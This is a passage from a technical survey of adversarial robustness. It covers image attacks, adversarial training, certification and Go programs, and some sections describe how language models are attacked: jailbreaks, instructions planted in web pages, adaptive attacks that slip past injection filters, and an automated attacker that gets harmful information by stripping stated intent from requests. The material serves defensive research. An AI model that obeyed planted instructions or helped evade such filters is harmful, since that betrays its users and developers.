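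Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks should not count. One changed the model's answer from "house" to "road" and another from "sea" to "mountain", and a lecture audience agreed with the new labels. If the right answer has changed, these are not adversarial examples. However, the audience saw only two pictures and chose from a short list of labels, which made it possible to guess, as in the studies of fooling images. A larger study, in which viewers take their time and answer in their own words, would be needed to establish how many of the model's errors are due to a change in the right answer.

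### Testing language models

Image tests have a correct label for each picture, an agreed limit on the perturbation and a gradient search that usually works, but tests of language models have none of these in the same form. Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that researchers now study problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. They point out that progress was slow even on small image perturbations, often because of careless testing, and that a general-purpose language model has no single well-defined task to secure.

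A weak search makes the upper bound looser. For text, the gradient gives only a rough guide to which replacements might help. Even if a program tests thousands of strings and finds no jailbreak, a patient person might still find one in an afternoon. Because a model that refuses everything would resist every jailbreak, testers also need to measure how often a defended model refuses harmless requests, just as they measure how often a detector rejects ordinary images.

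Adaptive attacks have had much the same effect on language-model defences as on image defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past existing defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. One common defence is a filter that scans incoming text for hidden instructions. An adaptive attacker looks for wording that passes the filter and that the model still follows. Carlini and Wagner solved the same two-part problem for image detectors.

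### When a higher cost is enough

Defenders can argue that a defence which a determined expert can break is still useful if it makes attacks harder. Whether this is a good argument depends on why one wants robustness. The reasons Carlini and colleagues give for studying defences include protecting against real attackers and measuring the progress of machine learning. For the second purpose, the difficulty of an attack is irrelevant, because the error exists whether or not anyone has the resources to find it.

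The cost of an attack matters for security, but Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker's computing time artificially. They do not count a model as more robust because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Ten seconds of computing would cost only about half a cent, assuming a graphics card costs two dollars an hour.

Making an attack more expensive protects a system if the attacker has to pay the cost again for every attempt and the total exceeds the likely gain. This is most plausible when the weights are secret and the attacker has to query the live system. If an attack needs 10,000 queries at one cent each, a defence that triples the number of queries raises the cost from $100 to $300 and gives the defender more chances to notice the attack. The phishing and spam cases that Apruzzese and colleagues studied suggest that many criminals choose the cheapest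 method, so a moderate cost may be enough to deter them.

A defence that works by making attacks harder gives much weaker protection if the attacker has to do the work only once. A universal perturbation works on many images, a transferred attack needs no queries, and anyone can reuse a published attack program. Masked gradients mainly delay the first attacker, who has to work out the right substitute. A defender who claims to have made attacks harder should therefore measure how much effort the best adaptive attack takes. Detectors that searched query logs, for example, looked strong until Feng and colleagues adapted standard attacks to them.

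## Adversarial training and the effect of scale

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks generated against it, is the main defence against small perturbations that has held up under re-testing. Mądry and colleagues wrote its goal as two nested problems:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the training examples. The inner problem is the fixed-budget attack, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low under that attack. Ordinary training solves only the outer problem, with δ fixed at zero.

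Adversarial training approximates the inner problem with projected gradient descent. The following training step on CIFAR-10 uses the settings from Bartoldson and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

1. Draw a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 labelled images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each image, with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
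3. Keep the original labels, and compute how the loss on the attacked images would change if each weight changed a little.
4. Shift the weights in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Draw the next batch and attack the updated network.

Adversarial training has to use new attacks each time, because a network can learn to handle a fixed collection of attacked images and still fail on others. Bartoldson's group also used a loss called TRADES, which adds the loss on the unaltered image to a penalty for any change in the network's output under attack. Trainers can adjust the penalty to balance accuracy on unaltered images against accuracy on attacked ones.

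### Cost, overfitting and unfamiliar attacks

Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

A one-step attack avoids most of this computation, but the network may learn to resist only that attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported that ImageNet networks trained this way could score higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The attack uses the true label to build the perturbation, and the networks had learned to infer the label from the perturbation. The researchers called this "label leaking".

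Newer one-step methods work well at small perturbation budgets but fail at large ones. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one such method reached 22.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255, close to the 23.8% from ten-step training. At 32/255, it reached 0%, compared with 4.1% for ten-step training.

Adversarial training also protects poorly against kinds of change that it did not include. In the four-pixel example, an L-infinity attack lowers the classifier's score equally whether the weights are lopsided or even, so training against that attack on pictures with even rows does not favor the even weights. But an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.18 can lower the lopsided score by 1.05 and the even score by only 0.9. The picture (0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4) scores 1.0 with both sets of weights, so this attack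 can flip only the lopsided classifier's answer. The new answer is wrong because the top row is still brighter after the attack.

Adversarial training requires the trainer to specify the attacker's options in advance, and nobody can list every change to an input that doesn't alter the right answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) consider this a more fundamental problem than the amount of computation the training takes. The network's design can help a little. Singh, Croce and Hein reported in 2023 that replacing the first stage of some ImageNet networks with a small stack of convolutions made them more robust to L1 and L2 perturbations, even though the networks had been trained only on L-infinity attacks.

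### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2018

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any known evaluation has found, which usually comes from AutoAttack. These entries mark the main steps on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Training on projected gradient descent | 87.14% | 44.04% |
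| 2019 | The TRADES loss (budget 7.9/255) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network with extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | More varied alterations of the training images | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first row is the work of Mądry and colleagues. They measured a robust accuracy of 45.8%, and stronger attacks have lowered that figure by less than two percentage points. An ordinary network on the same list has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero.

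Much of the progress came from extra data. In the 2020 paper, the same network design reaches a robust accuracy of 65.87% with extra images and 57.14% without them. Other changes brought smaller gains. A chart in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) shows the best result rising from 53.08% to 53.42% with early stopping, and from 60.07% to 61.10% with a redesigned network.

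In April 2026 the list had no entry from later than 2024. This may reflect a lack of submissions as much as a lack of progress. One of the 2024 entries, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack that worked around its added component lowered its score to 73.10%, which put it in second place.

Robust accuracy is lower on harder datasets. The RobustBench leader on CIFAR-100 has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy. ImageNet tests use half the perturbation budget, 4/255. According to Zaremba and colleagues, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reached 71% robust accuracy and 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet with a network of about a billion weights, trained on about five billion examples. Earlier work scored more than ten points lower. The smaller ResNet-101 in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, trained on three-step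 attacks, scored 71.0% on 1,000 clean ImageNet pictures and 42.2% under AutoAttack.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras and others argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some tasks force a choice between robustness and accuracy. In their example, the label is +1 or −1 and must be predicted from one strong measurement and many weak ones. Suppose the strong measurement equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, while each of 10,000 weak measurements averages 0.03 times the label, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak measurement is nearly useless, but the average of all of them has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

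An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can shift every weak measurement by twice its mean, which gives their average the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same budget cannot reverse the strong measurement, so a classifier that uses only that measurement is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Tsipras and others proved that no classifier in this example can maximize both clean and robust accuracy. One with a clean accuracy of 99% has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

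More training data cannot help here, because the limit comes from the task itself. But the result depends on the strong measurement being wrong 5% of the time. If that measurement were always right, the best robust classifier would also be the most accurate. Photographs look more like this second case, since people identify them accurately and are rarely misled by small perturbations.

Schmidt and others gave a different explanation in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Another invented task has 10,000 measurements per example. Their averages follow a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s in one class and the reverse of that pattern in the other. Within each class, every measurement has a standard deviation of 6. A simple classifier reverses the signs of the training examples from the second class, then averages all the examples and uses the result as its weights.

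With a single training example, the weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels out on new inputs and clean accuracy is already 99.7%. An attacker can shift every measurement against its weight, noisy or not, so an L-infinity budget of 0.5 reduces accuracy to almost zero. Robust accuracy is about 86% with ten examples and close to 100% with a hundred. Schmidt and others proved that in tasks of this kind, the number of examples needed for robustness can grow roughly with the square root of the number of measurements, even where one example is enough for clean accuracy.

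The leaderboard partly supports them. When the 2020 network received extra images, its clean accuracy rose from 85.29% to 91.10%, and its robust accuracy rose too. This suggests that the trade-off is not built entirely into the task, although a network that is still short of data can improve on both measures before it reaches any limit set by the task.

Extra data has so far reduced the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training but has not eliminated it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust models from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. At L-infinity budgets, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Only two of the 184 matched models did better than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

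These averages are approximate because Bunzel had to use a related design for about half the models, as nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Many of the robust models also trained on millions of extra images that the ordinary networks lacked, so with equal data the gap would probably be larger.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. The models also differed in design, so the comparison cannot show that accuracy was the cause, but it suggests that robustness does not automatically improve as classifiers become more accurate.

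### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

If data and larger networks raised robust accuracy from 44% to 74%, more of both might finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training eight sizes of one network design, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the results with a formula of the kind that developers use to plan language models:

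L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited in size. The group also let B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

The fit showed that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of training computation, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the record-holder, which had 267 million. A larger training run then produced the current record of 73.71%.

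The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time. The record run used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extrapolates almost nine orders of magnitude beyond it. The forecast also assumes the same training method and network design, so a better method could make it irrelevant.

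To see whether people do better, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. If they had also got the other 7,371 right, their average accuracy on the full test set would have been 90.46%. The group judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer showed a recognisable example of their labelled class. On 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

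The match between the predicted ceiling and human accuracy may be partly a coincidence. The three people who labelled the images were researchers on the project, and the attacks targeted the network, not them. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels across and can be hard to read. The group's figures imply that people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly and between 85% and 89% of the clean versions. Three or four of the missing ten points therefore come from pictures they misread even without an attack.

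### Larger language models

Language models have grown far more than image classifiers, and they do many more things well. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether size alone makes language models harder to fool. They trained ten models from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and several from the newer Qwen2.5 family to sort text into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email. Their main attack, GCG, added ten word fragments to the end of each text.

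Without adversarial training, whether larger models were harder to fool depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to decide which of two words was longer.

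Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, the group attacked the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and clean texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in the image studies. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same robustness.

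Model size mattered more when the attack's position changed. After training on attacks at the end of a text, large models also resisted most attacks inserted 90% of the way through, while small models improved slowly or not at all. No model performed well against attacks placed at the beginning. Moving the attack is a small change for an attacker, since the method and the number of added fragments stay the same.

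Howe and colleagues also measured how much more computation an attacker needs to maintain a 2% success rate as the defender trains a model for longer. When the defender doubled its computation, the attacker could maintain that rate with less than twice its previous computation, so attackers had the advantage at every model size tested. Larger models did require more computation to attack, and the group suggests that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues. This forecast is based on classifiers with two possible answers, where a successful attack is clearly defined, and it may not apply to models that write free text.

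### More computation before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them work for longer without retraining them. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether working longer makes two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

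For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as the model used more computation. In a few cases it rose first, probably because a model using very little computation could not follow the attacker's more complicated instructions. The pattern was similar when the model read a web page with planted instructions. It also mostly held when the attacker had access to the weights and could tune the model's internal word representations directly, although tuning enough of them still defeated the defence.

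The group then asked forty people to attack o1-preview without telling them how long the model was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning settings and 22.6 at the highest. Doubling the attackers' work is useful, but the effect is much weaker than in the arithmetic tests, where attack success rates were near zero.

Extra reasoning did not help much when the rules were vague. An automated attacker that tried to obtain information for harmful purposes succeeded within a few attempts at every setting. It typically removed the stated bad intent from the request, which made it unclear whether an answer broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result to this ambiguity and not to a lack of robustness, but the outcome is the same for someone trying to prevent misuse. They also found a prompt that made o1-mini easier to attack by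 making it reason less, although a developer could watch for unusually short reasoning.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that more inference-time compute improves robustness in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but found that the effect reversed if the attacker could read the intermediate steps. When the attacker wants forbidden information, a longer text has more places where it might appear. If each step had an independent 1% chance of revealing it, ten steps would reveal it about 10% of the time and a hundred steps about 63% of the time.

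*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helps models most when they are already robust, and that model size does not explain the difference. It hypothesizes that a model can resist an attack by reasoning only if the attacked input still resembles its training data. If so, longer reasoning cannot replace adversarial training, but even a small amount of adversarial training would make longer reasoning more effective.

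Longer reasoning has had mixed results against attacks on images. Zaremba and colleagues found that a version of o1 classified perturbed pictures more accurately when it reasoned for longer. But its accuracy on the clean versions also rose, and the perturbations came from an attack on another company's model. More reasoning did not protect GPT-5.5 against the image attack of Nie and colleagues, possibly because that attack corrupts the model's internal description of the picture before the reasoning starts.

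## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

A certificate is a proof that a model gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given input. A simple certificate for the four-pixel classifier proves that no perturbation with an L-infinity norm below 0.1 can change its answer for the original picture.

Withstanding an attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a proof. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an "8" that a small network still classified correctly after 200 steps of projected gradient descent with ten random restarts. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same size limit that made the network classify the image as a "2".

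Certified accuracy, the share of test images with a correct and provably stable answer, is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, and the two can be close. A comparison in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) includes a CIFAR-10 network with 35.7% accuracy under attack and 35.3% certified accuracy, both at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are 0.4 percentage points apart.

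### Carrying an interval through a layer

Bound propagation works out the lowest and highest value that each unit can take, one layer at a time. Consider a tiny network with two pixels, p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, and an L-infinity budget of 0.1. An attacker can move p anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and q anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The first layer has two units:

- a = p − q, which lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4;
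- b = p + q, which lies between 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2.

Both then pass through ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It has no effect here because neither interval includes negative values. The network's score is b − a − 0.45, and it outputs "bright" if the score is positive. The intervals give a minimum score of 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05 and a maximum of 1.2 − 0 − 0.45 = 0.75. Because the minimum is negative, the method cannot certify the output.

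Yet no attack within the budget can succeed. Since (p + q) − (p − q) = 2q, the score equals 2q − 0.45, which lies between 0.15 and 0.55. The intervals don't reflect this because they give the range of each unit but not how the units depend on each other. The lowest value of b requires p = 0.5 and the highest value of a requires p = 0.7, so no single picture can produce both values.

For a layer with weights W, Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre and its radius, which is half its width:

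new centre = W × old centre + bias

new radius = |W| × old radius

|W| contains the absolute value of every weight, so uncertainties add up and never cancel. In the example, the final interval is twice as wide as the true range. In a deeper network, the next layer would start from this widened interval and usually widen it further. If each of ten layers made the interval twice as wide as necessary, the final interval would be about 1,000 times too wide.

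Training can keep the intervals narrow. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on the worst scores the intervals allow, with the correct label at its lowest possible score and all other labels at their highest. They started with a budget of zero and raised it slowly. Computing the intervals takes only about as much work as running the network twice, and training made even these crude bounds fairly tight.

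### Splitting the problem into cases

A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves that the answer is stable or finds a counterexample. It splits the problem whenever the bounds are too loose. In the two-pixel example, it could treat values of p below and above 0.6 separately. In the lower half, b is at least 0.8 and a is at most 0.3, so the score is at least 0.05. In the upper half, b is at least 0.9 and a is at most 0.4, so the score is also at least 0.05. The score is positive in both cases, which proves that the answer is stable.

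Images have too many pixels for this, so verifiers of large networks usually split on ReLU units whose input could be either negative or positive. The unit outputs zero in the negative case and passes its input on unchanged in the positive case. Twenty such units could produce over a million cases, but the verifier stops splitting a case once the bounds settle it. The leading tools also carry linear formulas through the network instead of plain intervals. In the example, such formulas would have shown immediately that p cancels out.

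An annual competition compares these programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, and the organisers rescaled the totals so that each of the 24 sets of problems counted equally. The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 2,344.0 out of 2,400 and solved 94% of the problems. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 2,278.6, and PyRAT came third with 1,813.6.

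The 94% includes many easy problems. One set of 60 came from image classifiers trained to be certifiable, and the organisers deliberately included problems that α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to solve within 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, and Vibecheck solved 33.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one for the winner. On a set of 200 problems about vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the competition rules accept a reported proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

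Rounding can also undermine these guarantees, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of a computer's calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier the group tested. This is a concern for anyone who verifies a network from a supplier they do not trust, but it does not mean that certificates for ordinary networks often fail.

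### Randomised smoothing

Bound propagation has to compute bounds through every layer, which gets harder as networks grow. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's predicted labels. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the network predicts most often when random noise is added to the image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a procedure for certifying an image with this method.

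1. Choose a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the bell-curve noise added to every colour value. Train the network on images with this noise, since it may otherwise classify them badly.
2. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
3. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
4. From this count, compute a lower bound p on the candidate's true probability, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
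5. If p is above one half, certify the label within the L2 radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, so R = 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.163. No perturbation with an L2 norm below 1.163 can change the smoothed classifier's answer.

The proof works because a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the candidate cannot lose many votes. In the worst case, the network's decision boundary is flat and at right angles to δ, and the candidate's probability falls to

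Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a share of the curve. In the example, a perturbation with a norm of 0.5 lowers the probability from 99% to no less than 91%. At 1.163 the worst case reaches 50%, and the majority is no longer certain. The argument assumes nothing about the network's design or size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is possible without further knowledge of the network.

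A change with a norm of 1.163, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 image, alters each value by about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than one brightness step (1/255, or about 0.004). An attacker could also concentrate the change, and a norm of 1.0 is enough to change 100 pixels by 25 steps each, according to Cohen and colleagues. The noise is far larger, with a typical norm of about 194.

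Each certificate took 110 seconds on ImageNet, while a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, and clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.0. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, p is only about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. The certificate rules out a different label, but a perturbation just inside the radius can still make the vote so close that the classifier usually abstains.

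### Certified accuracy since 2018

Another approach is to limit how quickly a network's score can change. If the score has a Lipschitz constant K, meaning it changes by at most K per unit of L2 distance, no perturbation smaller than the score divided by K can flip the answer. For the four-pixel classifier, K is √(16 + 1 + 1 + 16), or 5.83, so the picture with a score of 1.0 has a certified radius of 0.17. With even weights, K is 5 and the radius is 0.2.

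Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a deep network's layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such work, calls this estimate overly pessimistic. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) get a tighter bound by using weight matrices that preserve distances exactly, which each have a constant of 1. Their networks have up to two billion weights and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at an L2 budget of 1.

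*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.7% for randomised smoothing on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5. On CIFAR-10, it reports 8.5% at a radius of 2.0 with a noise level of 0.25. That radius is eight times the noise level, far beyond what the method of Cohen and colleagues can certify with 100,000 samples, so the result must depend on an additional argument.

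| Images | Budget | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 32.0% | Gowal and colleagues, 2018 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues, 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 2/255 | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues, 2026 |
| TinyImageNet | L-infinity, 1/255 | 28.4% | Ladner and colleagues, 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 (0.42) | 42.5% | *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, 2025 |
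| ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 37% | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 |
| ImageNet | L2, 2.0 | 19% | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 |
| ImageNet | L2, 1.5 | 32.7% | *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, 2026 |

The ImageNet figures are probably not the highest available. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) finds that smoothing methods that use diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise, still do better than its own method, although they take 9 to 12 times as long.

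Certified accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 rose by only 3.5 points in eight years, while the best accuracy under attack rose from 44% to 74%. The main reason is apparently that training a network to keep the bounds tight prevents it from learning much that would be useful. The network with 35.5% certified accuracy has a clean accuracy of just 57%, compared with 94% for the network with the best accuracy under attack. Slow verifiers matter less, since α,β-CROWN ran out of time on only 1.3% of the test images for the network with 35.5%. Better verifiers could help more at 2/255, where one wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.3% and the verifier ran out of time on another 14.3% of the images.

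### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate holds only for the norm and budget in the proof. The network with 42.5% certified accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.42 classifies only 21.0% of images correctly under L-infinity attacks of 8/255. Those attacks can change all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, so their L2 norm can reach 1.74.

Physical changes, such as stickers or camera movements, usually need their own certificates. *CertMask* (2025) certifies ImageNet classifiers against square patches that cover up to 3% of the pixels, about 39 by 39 in a 224 × 224 image. In the 2026 competition, the best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties in a set of problems about a moving camera, but the movements were tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre.

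A certified label can still be wrong. In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025), Cullen, Montague and colleagues point out that a classifier which always gives the same label would earn a certificate for every input. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) exploits this with its "Shadow Attack", which makes changes that are large in the norm but hard to notice, so that the model mislabels the image and also issues a certificate with a large radius. The proof is correct, since small changes to the altered image do not change the wrong label. The digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered show a related failure, in which the certified label stays the same although the correct label has changed.

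Cullen and colleagues conclude that users may mistake a certificate for evidence that an input is safe and drop other protections. They also warn that certificates help attackers by revealing where no adversarial example exists, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

Certificates for text mostly cover classifiers. *CluCERT* (2025) defines a certificate as a proof that a sentence keeps its label if an attacker changes at most d words. Generated text has no single label to protect. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which deals with poisoned training data, explains that changing one word fragment affects everything the model writes afterwards, and that many different answers may be acceptable. It therefore tries to certify that a particular harmful output will not appear, rather than that the text will stay the same.

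Even for classifiers, it is hard to turn "sentences with the same meaning" into a region that a verifier can check. In another set of competition problems, each box encloses the numerical representations of a sentence's paraphrases, and the task is to determine whether every point in the box gets the same label. The best tools proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample is a point in the box with a different label, and it may not correspond to any sentence.

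### Why certificates are still useful

The objection about stable wrong answers applies to an input of unknown origin, but not to certified accuracy. If certified accuracy is 35% on test images that represent ordinary use, then for about 35% of ordinary images, no attacker who stays within the budget can cause an error. This holds even if the defender does not know which inputs have been altered. A new attack cannot lower certified accuracy, although it can lower robust accuracy measured by attacks.

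Verifiers also find errors that standard attacks miss. One set of competition problems contains counterexamples that its designers made hard for projected gradient descent to find. A simple baseline tool that relied on that attack found none of them, while Vibecheck found 39. α,β-CROWN found 45, but its team had designed the problems.

Certificates are most convincing where a rule fixes the right answer and the inputs are physical quantities. The competition includes 45 small networks that use five numbers about an aircraft's situation to advise it how to turn to avoid a collision. The properties to check are rules that must hold over ranges of those numbers, so researchers don't need a norm to stand in for human judgement. When researchers first studied these problems, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two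 minutes per problem, proving 139 properties and finding violations of the other 47.

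## How weak opponents defeat superhuman Go programs

Computer programs have dominated the board game Go since March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one, as the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* recounts. The rules of Go determine the winner, so no human judges are needed. But Go has far too many positions to check them all, so a program that beats professionals may still have weaknesses that no professional has found. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent that amateurs can beat but that won almost every game against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

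### Stones, liberties and eyes

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty crossing of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but captured stones leave the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty crossings next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two touching stones there share six. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group.

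An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent can play there only when it is the group's last liberty, because a stone placed there earlier would have no liberties of its own. A group with two separate eyes is therefore permanently safe. A group that cannot avoid capture is "dead" even while still on the board, and human players usually agree at the end of the game which stones are dead and remove them.

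A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection that only their stones surround. White also gets a bonus for moving second, which is 6.5 points in the games described here.

A cyclic group is a group whose stones form a large closed ring, often around some enemy stones. If more enemy stones surround the ring from outside, it can still run out of liberties, and its owner then loses the whole ring at once.

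### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move, called the policy, and an estimate of the chance of winning, called the value. In KataGo, the policy and value networks share most of their layers, although people often refer to them separately.

KataGo then searches. It builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time, and its number of visits is the number of positions it examines before each move. To decide which continuation to extend, it starts at the current position and, at each of its own turns, follows the move with the highest total of

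average value + α × policy × √N / (1 + n)

Here n is the number of visits the move has received, N is the total for all available moves, and α sets how much the search favours moves it has rarely tried. Suppose α is 1 and the search has made 90 visits to move A and 10 to move B. Move A has a policy of 0.8 and an average value of 0.55, so its total is 0.55 + 0.8 × 10/91 = 0.64. Move B has a policy of 0.2 and an average value of 0.50, so its total is 0.50 + 0.2 × 10/11 = 0.68. The next visit goes to B, even though A has the higher policy and average value. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. KataGo usually ends up playing the move with the most visits.

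The average values come from the network, except where the search reaches the end of a game. Search can therefore correct a mistaken estimate only by reaching later positions that the network evaluates correctly, and it can take a long time to try the right move if the network gives that move a very low policy probability.

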